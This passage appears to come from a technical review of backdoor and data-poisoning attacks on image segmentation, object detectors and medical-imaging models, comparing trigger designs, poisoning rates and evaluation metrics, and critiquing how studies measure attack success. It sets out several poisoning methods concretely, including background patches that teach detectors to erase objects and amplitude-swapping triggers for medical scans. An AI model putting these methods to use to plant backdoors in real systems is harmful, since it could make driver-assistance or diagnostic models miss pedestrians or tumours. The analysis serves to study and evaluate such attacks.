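| Black line, Li and colleagues | 10.7 | 0.733 | 0.232 |
| Hello Kitty, Lan and colleagues | 24.5 | 0.987 | 0.043 |
| Checkerboard, Mao and colleagues | 28.5 | 0.965 | 0.028 |
| Car to person | 40.1 | 0.995 | 0.004 |
| Car to road | 40.4 | 0.995 | 0.003 |
| Road to car | 35.0 | 0.987 | 0.017 |
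| Pavement to road | 37.4 | 0.994 | 0.004 |
| Single instance | 52.3 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Conditional | 42.7 | 0.995 | 0.015 |

All six new attacks change the image less than the earlier ones do, as measured by PSNR and LPIPS. SSIM is nearly the same for the Hello Kitty trigger (0.9871) and the faint circle in the road-to-car attack (0.9874). A viewer would spot the cartoon at once, but SSIM averages over the whole image, and nearly all of it is unchanged.

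PSNR has a similar weakness, because using one patch instead of two identical ones raises it by 3 decibels even though the remaining patch is just as visible. The single-instance attack's PSNR is 12 decibels higher than the car-to-road attack's, which means its mean squared change is 15 times smaller. That difference could come from fewer, smaller or fainter patches, so it doesn't by itself justify Zhang and colleagues' description of the images as "visually indistinguishable" from the originals.

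The reported PSNR of 10.7 for the black line is doubtful. A line eight pixels wide covers 1.6% of the area of a picture 512 pixels high, so the PSNR would be 18 even if the line turned pure white into pure black. Zhang and colleagues may have used a much thicker line or a different calculation. Either would make the older attack look more conspicuous than it originally was.

### How visible the false mask is

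None of these scores measures changes to the mask. When Li and colleagues use an ordinary wall as the trigger, the poisoned image is identical to the original, but its mask labels people as palms.

An annotator could notice a false mask by laying it over the photograph, but the chance of coming across one depends on the poisoning rate. Someone who opens 20 training examples at random has a 99% chance of including at least one poisoned example if the rate is 20%, 64% if it is 5% and 18% if it is 1%. They must then recognise the error. A car labelled as road is easy to see, but a tumour missing from the mask may be obvious only to a radiologist who reads the scan again.

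The random labels of Lan and colleagues let the attacker alter about 150 masks instead of 600, but each altered mask then has 50,000 scattered random labels, which would be about 27% of the mask for a PASCAL VOC image of 500 by 375 pixels. With fewer altered masks, an inspector who opens a few examples at random is less likely to come across one. But an altered mask is much easier to recognise because it would look speckled, and a simple program could find it by counting pixels whose label differs from all their neighbours'.

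Zhang and colleagues compare concealment only in images, without human viewers. In their main experiments, Li and colleagues and Lan and colleagues don't test whether people notice the altered masks either. Claims that these attacks are stealthy therefore rest on how the images look and on the clean scores. A direct test would give annotators a mix of poisoned and clean examples, with a fixed time for each, and report how many false masks they found and how many correct ones they rejected.

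### Activation by other patterns

A response to something that only resembles the trigger can also expose a backdoor. For example, a round sticker on a car might activate a backdoor whose trigger is a faint circle. Clean mIoU is a poor test for this because such patterns are rare in test images. Suppose 5 of 500 street scenes contain one, and the backdoor erases every car in them. If those scenes have a typical number of cars, the model loses about 1% of all car pixels, which lowers the IoU for cars by about one point and the mean over 19 classes by about 0.05 points.

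A backdoor triggered by a common object may noticeably reduce clean accuracy. In Li and colleagues' attack that relabels everything as wall, using a black line as the trigger changed pixel accuracy on clean images by less than one point, while using walls lowered it by six to seven points on all three networks. Li and colleagues don't say whether the clean test images included walls. If they did, the backdoor was probably responding to ordinary rooms and streets; otherwise, the model was making additional errors without any trigger.

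Evaluators can test for false activation by adding patterns that resemble the trigger to clean images, such as a different cartoon or a plain patch of the same size, and measuring the attack success rate (ASR) for each. FIBA, the attack on medical images, includes training meant to prevent false activation.

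## Object detection: attack goals and their metrics

A segmentation model's output always has the same form, but a detector's output varies from image to image. For the CT slice, it might contain five boxes or none, and two boxes can lie on the same organ. An attacker can add a box, remove one or change the class of an existing one. Before measuring these changes, an evaluator has to decide how confident and accurate a box must be to count as present.

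### From candidates to final boxes

Detectors start with many more boxes than there are objects. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that may contain something and then classifies each one. YOLO divides the picture into a grid and predicts boxes for every cell in a single pass. Several boxes usually cover the same object, so most detectors finish with non-maximum suppression. This step keeps the most confident box, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a set IoU, then repeats the process with the remaining boxes. If three "tumour" boxes with scores of 0.91, 0.85 and 0.40 cover the same spot, the detector keeps only the first. DETR, a transformer-based detector, doesn't need this step because its training matches each object to a single prediction.

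This step affects each of the attacker's goals differently. One confident candidate is enough to create a false tumour. To hide a real tumour, the backdoor has to suppress all the candidates, because if only the 0.91 box disappears, the 0.85 box survives and the tumour stays in the output. To turn a tumour into a cyst, the backdoor has to raise the cyst score and lower the tumour score, because most implementations compare boxes only within a class, so a cyst box and a tumour box on the same spot can both survive.

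### Four goals

*BadDet* (Chan et al., 2022) gives two reasons why backdoors are harder to plant in detectors than in classifiers. A detector locates and classifies several objects, so it has to learn how the trigger relates to each of them, not just to the whole image. Detectors such as Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 also have several modules and are more complex than classifiers.

BadDet defined four attacks that assume an attacker who can alter images and annotations but does not control training. The trigger was a half-transparent chessboard pattern. "Person" was the target class in the first three attacks and the victim class in the fourth.

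| Goal | Change to a poisoned training image | Poisoning rate | Trigger width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create an object | Trigger at a random point, with a new "person" box around it | 10% | 9 pixels |
| Relabel a nearby object | Trigger in the corner of each object's box, class changed to "person" | 30% | 29 pixels |
| Relabel all objects | One trigger in the corner of the image, every class changed to "person" | 30% | 49 pixels |
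| Make an object disappear | Trigger in the corner of each person's box, box deleted | 20% | 29 pixels |

### Choosing the reference boxes

Chan and colleagues report that clean mAP, the counterpart of clean mIoU, fell by less than 10%. They calculate average precision (AP) on triggered images against two sets of reference boxes.

The first set contains the boxes the attacker wants. A high AP for "person" means that the detector found the invented or relabelled people and was confident about them. This suits the first three goals, but an unpoisoned detector doesn't score zero. Suppose 30 of 100 objects really are people and the attacker wants all 100 labelled "person". A perfect detector with no backdoor finds all 30 real people and labels only those 30 as "person", which gives an AP of 0.30.

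This AP is undefined for disappearance attacks. The attacker's version of the image contains no people, so calculating recall would mean dividing by zero. The Dice score of an erased tumour has the same problem.

The second set contains the true boxes, so a low AP suggests that the attack worked, because vanished people count as misses and relabelled cars as false alarms. The table gives the AP for "person" in per cent. The VOC column for disappearance uses a larger version of that dataset.

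| Goal and reference boxes | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create, attacker's boxes | 89.1 | 70.8 | 90.1 | 81.2 |
| Relabel nearby, attacker's boxes | 80.3 | 56.7 | 70.5 | 59.6 |
| Relabel nearby, true boxes | 28.0 | 23.1 | 43.2 | 24.5 |
| Relabel all, attacker's boxes | 59.6 | 37.5 | 53.0 | 51.8 |
| Relabel all, true boxes | 58.0 | 32.5 | 58.0 | 30.3 |
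| Disappear, true boxes | 27.1 | 11.2 | 51.0 | 32.1 |
| Disappear, true boxes, no trigger | 76.6 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 75.3 |

The AP in the first row is higher than the same detectors' AP for people on clean images, which was 76.1% for Faster R-CNN on VOC. The invented people are all the same size and have a chessboard in the middle, so they are probably easier to find than real ones.

Averaging over classes almost completely hides an attack on one class, as it does with mean IoU. On COCO, which has 80 classes, the trigger cut Faster R-CNN's AP for people from 56.8% to 11.2% but lowered mAP against the true boxes only from 36.9% to 36.1%.

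### Counting boxes

The attack success rate (ASR) for detectors is usually a share of boxes. Chan and colleagues count a box only if its confidence and its IoU with the reference box are both above 0.5. For creation, they divide the "person" boxes that appear on triggers by the number of triggers. For the two relabelling attacks, they divide the boxes that change to "person" by the number of objects that aren't people. For disappearance, they divide the "person" boxes that vanish by the number of people.

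| Goal | Faster R-CNN, VOC | Faster R-CNN, COCO | YOLOv3, VOC | YOLOv3, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create | 98.1% | 95.4% | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Relabel nearby | 88.2% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 59.4% |
| Relabel all | 61.5% | 47.4% | 75.7% | 48.5% |
| Disappear | 67.3% | 80.0% | 55.3% | 57.4% |

One of the two rates of 75.7% may be a copying error, because according to the text, relabelling all objects always had a lower ASR than relabelling nearby ones. The AP against the attacker's boxes also differs by more than 17 points for that pair.

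Denominators vary here too. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 people without the trigger and 16 with it. Dividing the 64 lost detections by all 100 people gives 64%, while dividing by the 80 people found without the trigger gives 80%. Counting everyone missing from the triggered output gives 84%, but that includes 20 people the detector missed even without the trigger.

### When a score falls from 0.92 to 0.48

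At a confidence threshold of 0.5, a person whose score falls from 0.92 to 0.48 disappears from the detector's output. But AP has no fixed confidence threshold, so a correct box with a score of 0.48 still counts, and the score affects AP only through the box's rank. The table gives an example with one real person in the test set.

| Boxes on the triggered image | Disappeared at 0.5? | AP, true boxes |
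|---|---|---|
| Correct box at 0.92 | No | 1.00 |
| Correct box at 0.48 | Yes | 1.00 |
| Correct box at 0.48, false alarm at 0.60 | Yes | 0.50 |
| Correct box at 0.92, false alarm at 0.95 | No | 0.50 |
| No box | Yes | 0 |

In the second row, the ASR is 100% and the AP is perfect. In the fourth, the AP is halved although the detector still finds the person. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) reports the fourth-row problem in an earlier disappearance attack that had been evaluated by mAP. That attack shrank the boxes of triggered objects to zero height and width, and the resulting detectors often drew duplicate boxes and "phantom" boxes near the objects, which lower mAP even when no object has disappeared.

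Neither measure is enough for a user who acts on every box scoring above, say, 0.3, because the person with a score of 0.48 still counts as detected. An evaluator should therefore use the confidence threshold of the system being tested, or report the ASR at several thresholds. The choice of threshold probably matters little for the attacks in *BadDet*. Chan and colleagues report that the boxes they count as vanished had an average score below 0.22, compared with more than 0.75 without the trigger, and that over 80% scored below 0.15.

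The IoU threshold can also produce false disappearances. If a 40-by-40-pixel box around a pedestrian shifts 16 pixels sideways, its IoU with the original position falls to 0.43. At a threshold of 0.5 the pedestrian counts as missing, but a driver-assistance system would still detect something roughly where the pedestrian is.

### Which goals are harder

The results in *BadDet* give mixed support to its two reasons. Creating an object worked more than 95% of the time with a trigger nine pixels wide, at the lowest poisoning rate of the four attacks. For this goal, the detector only has to recognise the trigger and can ignore the other objects. Goals that involve real objects had lower success rates, as the first reason predicts. Chan and colleagues suggest that learning to cancel an object's features is harder than learning the trigger's features.

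The second reason, complexity, has less support. Faster R-CNN had a higher ASR than YOLOv3 for relabelling nearby objects and for disappearance on both datasets, even though it works in two stages and YOLOv3 in one. A proper test would compare detectors with classifiers, but Chan and colleagues didn't train any classifiers.

The order of difficulty also changes with the attack. *Mask-Based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (Shin, 2024) assumes an attacker who controls the training. A second network, trained alongside the detector, generates the trigger, a faint pattern spread over a whole box. On VOC, across Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, disappearance worked on 98–99.9% of objects, misclassification on 95–97% and creation on 87–95%. Creation was the easiest goal in *BadDet* but the hardest here, probably because Shin's invented objects vary in size and the detector has to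 match each one, while those in *BadDet* all measure 30 by 60 pixels. Clean mAP fell by at most 1.2 points.

Shin also describes a problem that doesn't arise with pixel labels. If a person is holding a dog, a trigger in the person's box may lie partly in the dog's box as well, so the detector is trained to ignore one triggered box and report the other. Shin therefore poisons every box that overlaps the first, then every box that overlaps those, and so on. This makes the training examples consistent but probably makes the attack less selective, since one trigger in a crowd could make the detector miss everybody.

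Rare victim classes are a problem for attackers in detection, as they are in segmentation. When Chan and colleagues changed the class from "person" to "sheep", the creation attack still worked 98.7% of the time, but the disappearance attack worked on only 37.2% of sheep. There were so few sheep to poison that the poisoning rate was 1% instead of 20%.

### Two labels on one object

A detector can draw both a "speed limit" box and a "stop" box around the same sign, whereas a classifier outputs only one label. The usual ASR for relabelling doesn't show whether the correct box remains. Dunnett and colleagues therefore add a second score, the true detection rate, which is the share of triggered objects that the detector still finds under their real class. They retrained the relabelling attack from *BadDet* on COCO with three detectors and compared it with their own attack.

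| Detector | *BadDet*: target class found | *BadDet*: true class still found | *BadDet+*: target class found | *BadDet+*: true class still found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 99.5% | 75.9% | 99.3% | 2.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.5% | 44.7% | 99.5% | 3.2% |
| DINO | 99.3% | 58.3% | 97.3% | 1.5% |

On FCOS, an attack with a success rate of 99.5% left the correct label in place for three out of four objects. Whether the attack would cause harm depends on how the larger system handles two conflicting boxes for the same object.

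The rates for the older attack are far above the 59–63% that Chan and colleagues themselves reported on COCO. They attributed their low figure to small objects, which the new test excludes. Dunnett and colleagues scale the trigger to a tenth of the object's shorter side and discard triggers below 4 pixels, so they test only objects that are at least 40 pixels on their shorter side.

Their own attack changes the training loss as well as the data. For every candidate box that overlaps a triggered object, they add the penalty

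−log[1 − σ(z − τ)],

where z is the detector's raw score for the object's true class, τ is a chosen boundary and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The penalty is 0.69 when σ is 0.5 and 4.6 when σ is 0.99, and it grows without limit as σ approaches 1. Because it applies to all overlapping candidates, it deals directly with the spare boxes that non-maximum suppression would otherwise let through. The ordinary loss then pushes the detector towards the target class or, if the attacker deleted the annotation, towards background.

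Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is unreliable for making objects disappear and succeeds at relabelling them only in limited settings. Their results suggest that these attacks can work, but that the choice of detector matters at least as much as the choice of goal. On DINO, deleting the boxes of triggered objects made 97.4% of them disappear, although clean mAP dropped from 50.4% to 38.0%. On traffic signs, the same method reached 94.4% with DINO and lost only three points of mAP, but it reached 4.2% with Faster R-CNN. With YOLOv5, the older relabelling attack did better than the new one on both attack success and mAP.

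### Poisoned images with correct annotations

All these attacks falsify annotations, which an inspector could notice. *Attacking by Aligning* (Cheng, Hu and Cheng, 2023) changes the images but not the annotations.

To make objects disappear, they paste small patches of coloured noise into the background of training images, by default five per image and never inside an object's box. The annotations remain correct, because there really is no object there. During training, YOLO lowers a loss that includes the term

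(C − Ĉ)²

for each candidate box, where C is the predicted confidence that the box contains an object and Ĉ is the value it should have. In the background, Ĉ is 0. The detector learns that a place with this patch contains nothing, and an attacker who later puts the patch on a car makes the detector treat the car as background.

To make the detector report objects that aren't there, the attacker pastes the patch onto real objects of the target class, such as hair dryers, in the training images. The detector then learns to treat the patch as part of a hair dryer.

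| Detector | Images altered for disappearance | Objects that disappear | False hair dryers created |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 10% | 93.5% | 99.1% |
| YOLOv8 | 10% | 85.9% | 96.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 100% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| DETR | 100% | 50.7% | 94.2% |

The patch hid at most 6.6% of objects from unpoisoned detectors. In a further test, apparently on YOLOv3, Cheng and colleagues made 92.6% of objects disappear by altering 5% of the images, and 43.9% by altering 1%.

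This is good evidence against the view that detectors are always harder to attack. Turner and colleagues found that a trigger on correctly labelled images mostly failed against classifiers unless they also distorted the images. Detection gives the attacker an advantage that ordinary classification lacks, because "nothing here" is both the correct answer for most of the area of most pictures and the answer the attacker wants for the victim. A detector can therefore learn the attack from correct annotations. The hair dryers show how little data may be enough, since they appear in only 0.16% of COCO's 118,000 training images, or about 190 pictures. Turner and colleagues' explanation may also apply here, in that a detector that sees so few hair dryers learns little about their shape and so relies on the patch.

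The 92.6% figure needs some qualification. Five per cent of COCO is 5,900 images, which contain about 29,500 patches in total. The test also leaves out small objects, because Cheng and colleagues require an object to be at least five times as wide and as tall as the patch. They put the patch at the centre of the object, and in YOLO the grid cell containing the centre predicts the object. This placement may be why the attack worked so much better on YOLO than on DETR, even though they altered all of DETR's training images.

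The attack works, but its success depends heavily on the size of the patch. When Dunnett and colleagues repeated it with triggers that grow and shrink with the object, only 32–38% of objects disappeared. For Faster R-CNN, the one detector in both studies, the rate fell from 77.0% in the original study to 38.2%. Varying the size of the background patches during training raised the overall range to 55–80%, though it lowered DINO's clean mAP by 12 points. The test didn't include YOLO, and its triggers were at most 24 pixels wide, compared with the original default of 30.

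### Attacks on the whole scene

Some attackers may want to disable a detector altogether instead of changing its output for particular objects. *Detector Collapse* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes two such outcomes for autonomous driving, overload and blindness. According to Dunnett and colleagues, the study calls the attacks "sponge" and "blinding" and shows that ordinary objects such as a basketball can serve as triggers.

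A blindness attack makes objects of every class disappear, so an evaluator can measure it by the share of all objects lost. An overload attack adds large numbers of false boxes and is harder to measure with the usual metrics. Suppose a detector finds both tumours in a test set with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and also draws 1,000 false boxes with a score of 0.3. The AP is still 1.00, because every false box ranks below the two correct ones. Yet a system that acts on every box scoring above 0.25 would act on 1,002 boxes. The extra boxes could also slow the detector down, since non-maximum suppression may have to compare up to about 500,000 pairs. Evaluators therefore need to measure the number of false boxes per image and the processing time for overload attacks.

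### Triggers in front of a camera

The appearance of a trigger on a real object changes with distance, light and viewing angle. In *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023) attribute low success outdoors mainly to training with fixed-size triggers. They scale the trigger to the object's bounding box and also train the detector on triggers disturbed by simulated physical noise. Ma, Li and colleagues (2022) used natural triggers in *Dangerous Cloaking*, and Dunnett and colleagues describe later work by the same group in which a particular T-shirt makes the detector miss its wearer.

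Dunnett and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of pasted and physical triggers, using traffic signs. They trained detectors with a blue square pasted onto the signs and tested them on photographs of signs that carried a real one. With the trigger in fixed positions, their disappearance attack worked on 93–98% of signs with pasted triggers and 60–85% of photographed signs with real ones. The older relabelling attack again shows why one score isn't enough. On Faster R-CNN, it gave 94% of the photographed signs the attacker's label, but the detector still found the true class for 99% of them.

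In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested how far a trigger can differ from the one used in training and still work. They trained DETR with a BadNets-style patch in the top left corner of the image, then moved the patch across a grid of 144 positions. Averaged over six attack goals, the success rate was 94.4% in the trained corner and 20.5% over all positions. When the goal was to relabel every object as a person, the rate fell from 85.2% to 4.5%. In a preliminary test of size, a patch trained at 50 pixels worked on 87% of images at that size, about 70% at 100 pixels and less than 10% at 10 pixels.

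Their own attack pastes photographs of a mug, taken from several angles, into the training images at random sizes and positions. It averaged 91.4% over all positions. The attacker controls the training and poisons 30% of the images in the relabelling attack and 70% in the disappearance attack, far more than a data supplier could realistically hide.

The fixed patch failed more because of how the attackers trained it than because of how detectors work. In 2022, Chan and colleagues had already put the trigger at random positions in both training and test images. With Faster R-CNN on VOC, their attack to relabel all objects then succeeded on 58.9% of them, compared with 61.5% when the trigger was in a fixed corner. Lan and colleagues' tests of distance in segmentation also support this explanation.

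The percentages in *DETOUR* also can't be compared directly with the box rates above, because Liu and colleagues count images. A relabelling attack succeeds if at least one object in the image gets the wrong class, so an image in which one car out of ten changes counts the same as one in which all ten do. The disappearance measure has the opposite bias, since a single surviving object makes the whole image a failure. For creation, any box that matches no real object counts, anywhere in the image. Ordinary false alarms therefore count as successes, which could explain why the fixed patch still scored 58% over all positions when the goal was to create objects of any class. Liu and colleagues give no rate for an unpoisoned detector for comparison.

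There is also some doubt about which dataset Liu and colleagues used. They say they trained on COCO, but their 50 training rounds took 3,868 seconds on a machine with one consumer graphics card. With 118,000 images per round, that would be more than 1,500 images a second, which is implausibly fast for DETR. Their unpoisoned DETR also has an mAP of 53.8%, compared with about 40% for the one that Cheng and colleagues trained on COCO. Both figures would make more sense for a smaller and easier dataset, such as the VOC images that Liu and colleagues used in preliminary tests. The attack is meant for real cameras, but they pasted the mug into the test images digitally, so they did not measure how well it works with an actual mug in front of a camera.

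## Medical images: the same triggers on three tasks

Attacks on different tasks are hard to compare reliably when the triggers and attackers also differ. *FIBA* reduces this problem by testing the same four triggers on a classifier, a segmentation model and a detector, all for medical images. The first trigger is a white patch of 6 by 6 pixels, as in BadNets. The second is another picture blended into the whole image at 15% strength. The third, WaNet, warps the image slightly, and the fourth, FIBA's own, changes the image's broad shading.

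All four worked almost every time on the classifier. They relabelled 22–71% of tumour pixels in segmentation and 11–17% of boxes in detection.

### Amplitude and phase

FIBA's trigger relies on the fact that any greyscale image is a sum of waves, which are striped patterns that brighten and darken regularly. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of stripes that fit across the image. Low-frequency waves produce broad shading, and high-frequency waves produce edges and fine texture. The Fourier transform calculates each wave's amplitude, which is how strongly its stripes stand out, and its phase, which is where they lie.

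Phase largely determines the layout. The outline of a kidney appears where many waves turn from dark to light, so shifting them would move or blur it. Strengthening a few broad waves changes the shading but mostly leaves the outline in place.

FIBA borrows amplitudes from an unrelated photograph, the trigger image. For each low-frequency wave, it calculates

new amplitude = (1 − α) × amplitude in the scan + α × amplitude in the trigger image,

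where α is the strength of the trigger. If a wave has an amplitude of 100 in the scan and 300 in the trigger image, an α of 0.2 raises it to 140. About 4% of the waves change in this way. The others keep their amplitudes, and all of them keep their phases. An inverse transform then turns the waves back into an image.

The broad shading of one photograph resembles that of many others, so the wrong photograph may activate the backdoor. In a test on skin lesions, amplitudes from other photographs activated it 83% of the time. Adding training images with the wrong photographs' amplitudes and the correct labels cut this to 7% and lowered attack success by less than half a percentage point.

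Other attacks change different parts of the spectrum. *WPDA* (2024) describes FTrojan, which alters middle and high frequencies in the colour channels. It then proposes an attack that first looks for the frequency bands that networks rely on most in a given dataset. *FreqDoor* (2026) transfers selected amplitudes into images for models that combine vision and language, and also leaves the phase unchanged. Such triggers can be hard to see in the image but still detectable. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) notes that FIBA's trigger remains visible in the frequency spectrum.

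### Four triggers, three tasks

The classification test used ISIC-2019, a set of 25,331 skin images in eight diagnostic categories, and the goal of the attack was to get every triggered image labelled "actinic keratosis". The segmentation test used 210 CT scans from KiTS-19, and the goal was to get kidney tumours labelled as kidney. The detection test used EAD-2019, which has 2,147 frames from endoscopy videos, and the goal was to get artefacts (flaws in the picture) labelled as surgical instruments.

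They split each dataset into three parts and trained three times, each time testing on the part left out of training. The table gives the mean attack success rate (ASR) and its spread over the three runs.

| Trigger | Skin lesions (images) | Kidney tumours (pixels) | Endoscopic artefacts (boxes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.85 ± 0.06% | 59.0 ± 18.1% | 10.5 ± 0.5% |
| Blended picture | 99.92 ± 0.06% | 67.6 ± 6.4% | 16.3 ± 2.4% |
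| Warp | 99.35 ± 0.07% | 21.7 ± 10.2% | 10.6 ± 1.6% |
| FIBA | 99.53 ± 0.08% | 71.4 ± 4.9% | 16.6 ± 0.8% |

The triggers performed almost equally well on classifiers, but in tumour segmentation the best trigger did more than three times as well as the worst. How well a trigger works on classifiers is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will work on a segmentation model.

*FIBA* claims an advantage over all three rivals, but its lead over the blended picture is 3.8 points for tumours and 0.3 points for artefacts. Both gaps are smaller than the spread between runs. The two triggers also damaged the tumour mask about equally, as the overlap with the true mask (IoU) shows:

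| Model | Tumour IoU, clean scans | Tumour IoU, triggered scans |
|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 56.2% | not reported |
| Patch | 52.5% | 34.4% |
| Blended picture | 53.0% | 21.6% |
| Warp | 53.1% | 49.8% |
| FIBA | 54.5% | 21.0% |

The patch averaged 59%, but its results varied widely between runs. Rates of 38%, 69% and 70%, for example, would give the same mean and spread, so the patch may have nearly matched FIBA in some runs and failed in another.

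The ranking also depends on how strong each trigger is. At an α of 0.1, *FIBA* reports an ASR of 58.8% on the kidney scans, the same as the patch. The researchers chose 0.2 after trying four values on these scans, because higher values produced abnormal shading. They describe no similar search for the other triggers. They ran WaNet at its default settings, which came from work on classifiers.

### Damaged pixels or a weak signal

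*FIBA* attributes the failures to the triggers' effect on individual pixels. A classifier needs only the overall content of the image, which survives a patch or a slight warp. A segmentation model has to learn what each pixel shows, so a trigger that changes the pixels' content but not the mask gives the model contradictory examples. FIBA's trigger keeps the image's phase, which preserves its layout, so the image still matches the mask.

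These results don't fit the argument well, though it makes sense in general. The patch covers 36 pixels, so it can directly conflict with at most 36 pixel labels. It leaves the rest of the tumour untouched, yet on average 41% of the tumour's pixels did not change to kidney.

The explanation looks even weaker for the warp. Shifting the image without the mask produces wrong labels along borders, but the poisoned mask has no border between tumour and kidney because the attacker has relabelled the tumour as kidney. Only the outer edge of the kidney could be mislabelled this way. The model segmented the kidney equally well with and without the warp, with an IoU of 93.6% in both cases, so the warp evidently did little to stop it from recognising what the pixels showed.

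The warp may have been too faint for the segmentation model to detect. The patch may have worked poorly because it has to change the prediction at the tumour from wherever it is placed, whereas the blended picture and FIBA's shading cover the whole image, including the tumour. Dräger and colleagues' results on aerial images are consistent with this explanation, since a patch did badly there and a picture blended into the coarse structure of the whole image did well.

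The kidney model works in two stages, which may also have made the patch less effective. One network finds the region around the kidney, and a second separates tumour from kidney inside that region. If the researchers added the patch to the corner of the full slice, cropping could have removed it before the image reached the second network. They don't say at which stage they added the triggers.

### How much of the gap comes from the task

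The poisoning rates were 10% for classification, 20% for detection and 30% for segmentation. The segmentation attack did worse than the classification attack despite having three times the poisoning rate, so the unequal rates can't explain its lower score. If anything, the gap would be larger at equal rates. The researchers also set the mix of clean and poisoned images in every training batch, which gave them more control than an outsider who only supplies data would have.

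Trigger strength doesn't explain the gap either. On the classifier, FIBA's success rate was 98.5% at a trigger strength (α) of 0.1 and 99.5% at 0.2. On the kidney scans, it was 58.8% and 71.4% at the same strengths.

However, the attacks did not have equally demanding goals, because only the segmentation attack was selective. The study doesn't report results for a classifier that changes melanoma to actinic keratosis but keeps the other diagnoses, which would be a closer match.

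The three tasks also differed in how much varied poisoned data they had. Two-thirds of each dataset was used for training, so a 10% poisoning rate means about 1,700 skin images. For the kidney data, a 30% rate covers the slices of about 42 patients, and slices from one patient look much alike. The detector had about 290 poisoned frames.

The ordinary tasks also differed in difficulty. The unpoisoned classifier was right 86% of the time, but the unpoisoned segmentation model had a tumour IoU of only 56%. If that model missed about as many tumour pixels as it wrongly added, it missed 28% of the tumour without any attack. It probably labelled many of those pixels as kidney, which counts as success for the attacker.

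This matters most for the warp. By the same estimate, the model trained with warped images missed 31% of tumour pixels on clean scans and 34% on warped ones, so most of its 21.7% success rate may be ordinary error. *FIBA* gives no success rate for the unpoisoned model. If that rate were 20%, the earlier correction for ordinary errors would lower the success rates to 2% for the warp, 49% for the patch, 60% for the blended picture and 64% for FIBA.

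The detection results are weaker still. The patch and the warp are very different triggers, yet their success rates are almost the same, at 10.5% and 10.6%. Both rates may reflect how often the detector confuses artefacts with instruments even without a trigger. If so, FIBA's trigger changed only about 7% of the boxes that were not already wrong. The detector also performed poorly on clean images, with a mean average precision of about 19% for artefacts, and a trigger is unlikely to relabel an artefact that the detector misses.

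On everyday photographs, Chan and colleagues relabelled 59–88% of nearby objects, so detectors don't resist relabelling in general. The endoscopy result is due more to the small dataset and weak detector than to detection as a task.

There is still good evidence that a small patch that almost always fools a classifier can be unreliable against a segmentation model, even at three times the poisoning rate. It is unclear how much of the 28-point gap for FIBA's trigger comes from the spatial output, because the goal, the images and the unit for measuring success also changed.

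### Brain scans and pen marks

Much of the later medical work attacks classifiers, even when the data come from a segmentation benchmark. In *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) used brain MRI scans that already had tumour masks. They reduced each mask to a yes-or-no label for whether the slice contained a tumour, then trained classifiers on those labels. The attack made the classifiers label healthy slices as having tumours. The researchers connect this error with insurance fraud.

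Their simplest trigger changes every black background pixel from 0 to 1, a difference that nobody can see. With 10% of the data poisoned, it worked on all the triggered test slices with three different networks. A second trigger shifts pixels by up to 10 positions in a picture 224 pixels wide and worked on 96%. The third test used skin photographs that showed doctors' pen marks. After they labelled every marked lesion malignant, the classifier classified 96% of the marked test images as malignant.

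The slices were easier than those in a hospital, because the researchers had excluded tumours that were very small or had unclear outlines. The shifted-pixel trigger and *FIBA*'s warp both move pixels, and both succeeded on classifiers. The shift is stronger, but nobody has tested it on a segmentation model. Such a test would help to show whether warps fail on segmentation because they are faint or because they move pixels.

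Nikulins and colleagues leave open whether a trigger can make a segmentation model outline the wrong region. *FIBA* had already shown that a trigger can remove much of a tumour from the mask, although removing part of a region isn't quite the same as outlining one somewhere else.

Pen marks can also create a backdoor in a medical dataset without an attacker. If doctors mark suspicious lesions more often than harmless ones, a classifier may learn to rely on the marks instead of the skin's appearance. The natural pattern in this dataset was the opposite, with 294 marked images in the benign class and 41 in the malignant one.

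### Triggers in the scanner's raw data

A CT scanner measures how much X-ray gets through the body from many angles, and software reconstructs the slice from these measurements. In *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues put the trigger into the measurements, before reconstruction.

Reconstruction spreads local changes in the raw data across the slice. A bright point becomes a streak, so a small patch leaves visible damage. Yang and colleagues therefore learned a trigger from two signals, one for what would change the classifier's answer and one for what would affect the reconstruction. They tested it on lung scans from 104 patients with COVID-19 and 56 people without it. The table gives PSNR, which measures similarity to the original slice (higher is better).

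| Trigger in the raw data | ASR (images) | PSNR |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 98.1% | 16.2 |
| FIBA, amplitudes from a reconstructed slice | 99.6% | 37.9 |
| FIBA, amplitudes from raw data | 92.1% | 34.1 |
| Learned from the classifier alone | 100.0% | 5.3 |
| Learned from both | 98.4% | 42.0 |

The learned trigger also had a sharp threshold. It worked on 2.7% of images at a tenth of its usual strength and on 97.9% at three-tenths, while the PSNR hardly changed. If other tasks have such thresholds too, testing a trigger at a single strength, as most comparisons do, can give the wrong impression of how well it works.

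Yang and colleagues suggest that a hacker would need access only to the scanner. This understates the requirements, because someone must also train the classifier on triggered data, and learning the trigger uses that classifier's gradients. The clean accuracy of 99.8% may also be inflated, because the researchers assigned images to training and testing at random, so slices from one patient could appear in both. They leave segmentation to future work.

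This kind of trigger might suit a segmentation attack, since the reconstruction would spread it over the whole slice. Avoiding streaks would also matter more, because a streak could damage the mask even without a backdoor.

### Shared models and shared training

Hospitals often have too little labelled data to train a large model, so they adapt one trained by someone else. *BAPLe* (2024) attacks this step by poisoning the learned prompt while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. On a set of tissue images, poisoning 8 of 288 examples was enough for a success rate above 90%. Its successor, *BAPLe++*, also considers an attacker who uploads a backdoored prompt to a public repository, where hospitals download it for their own models. The attack again targets a single class and succeeds when the model predicts that class.

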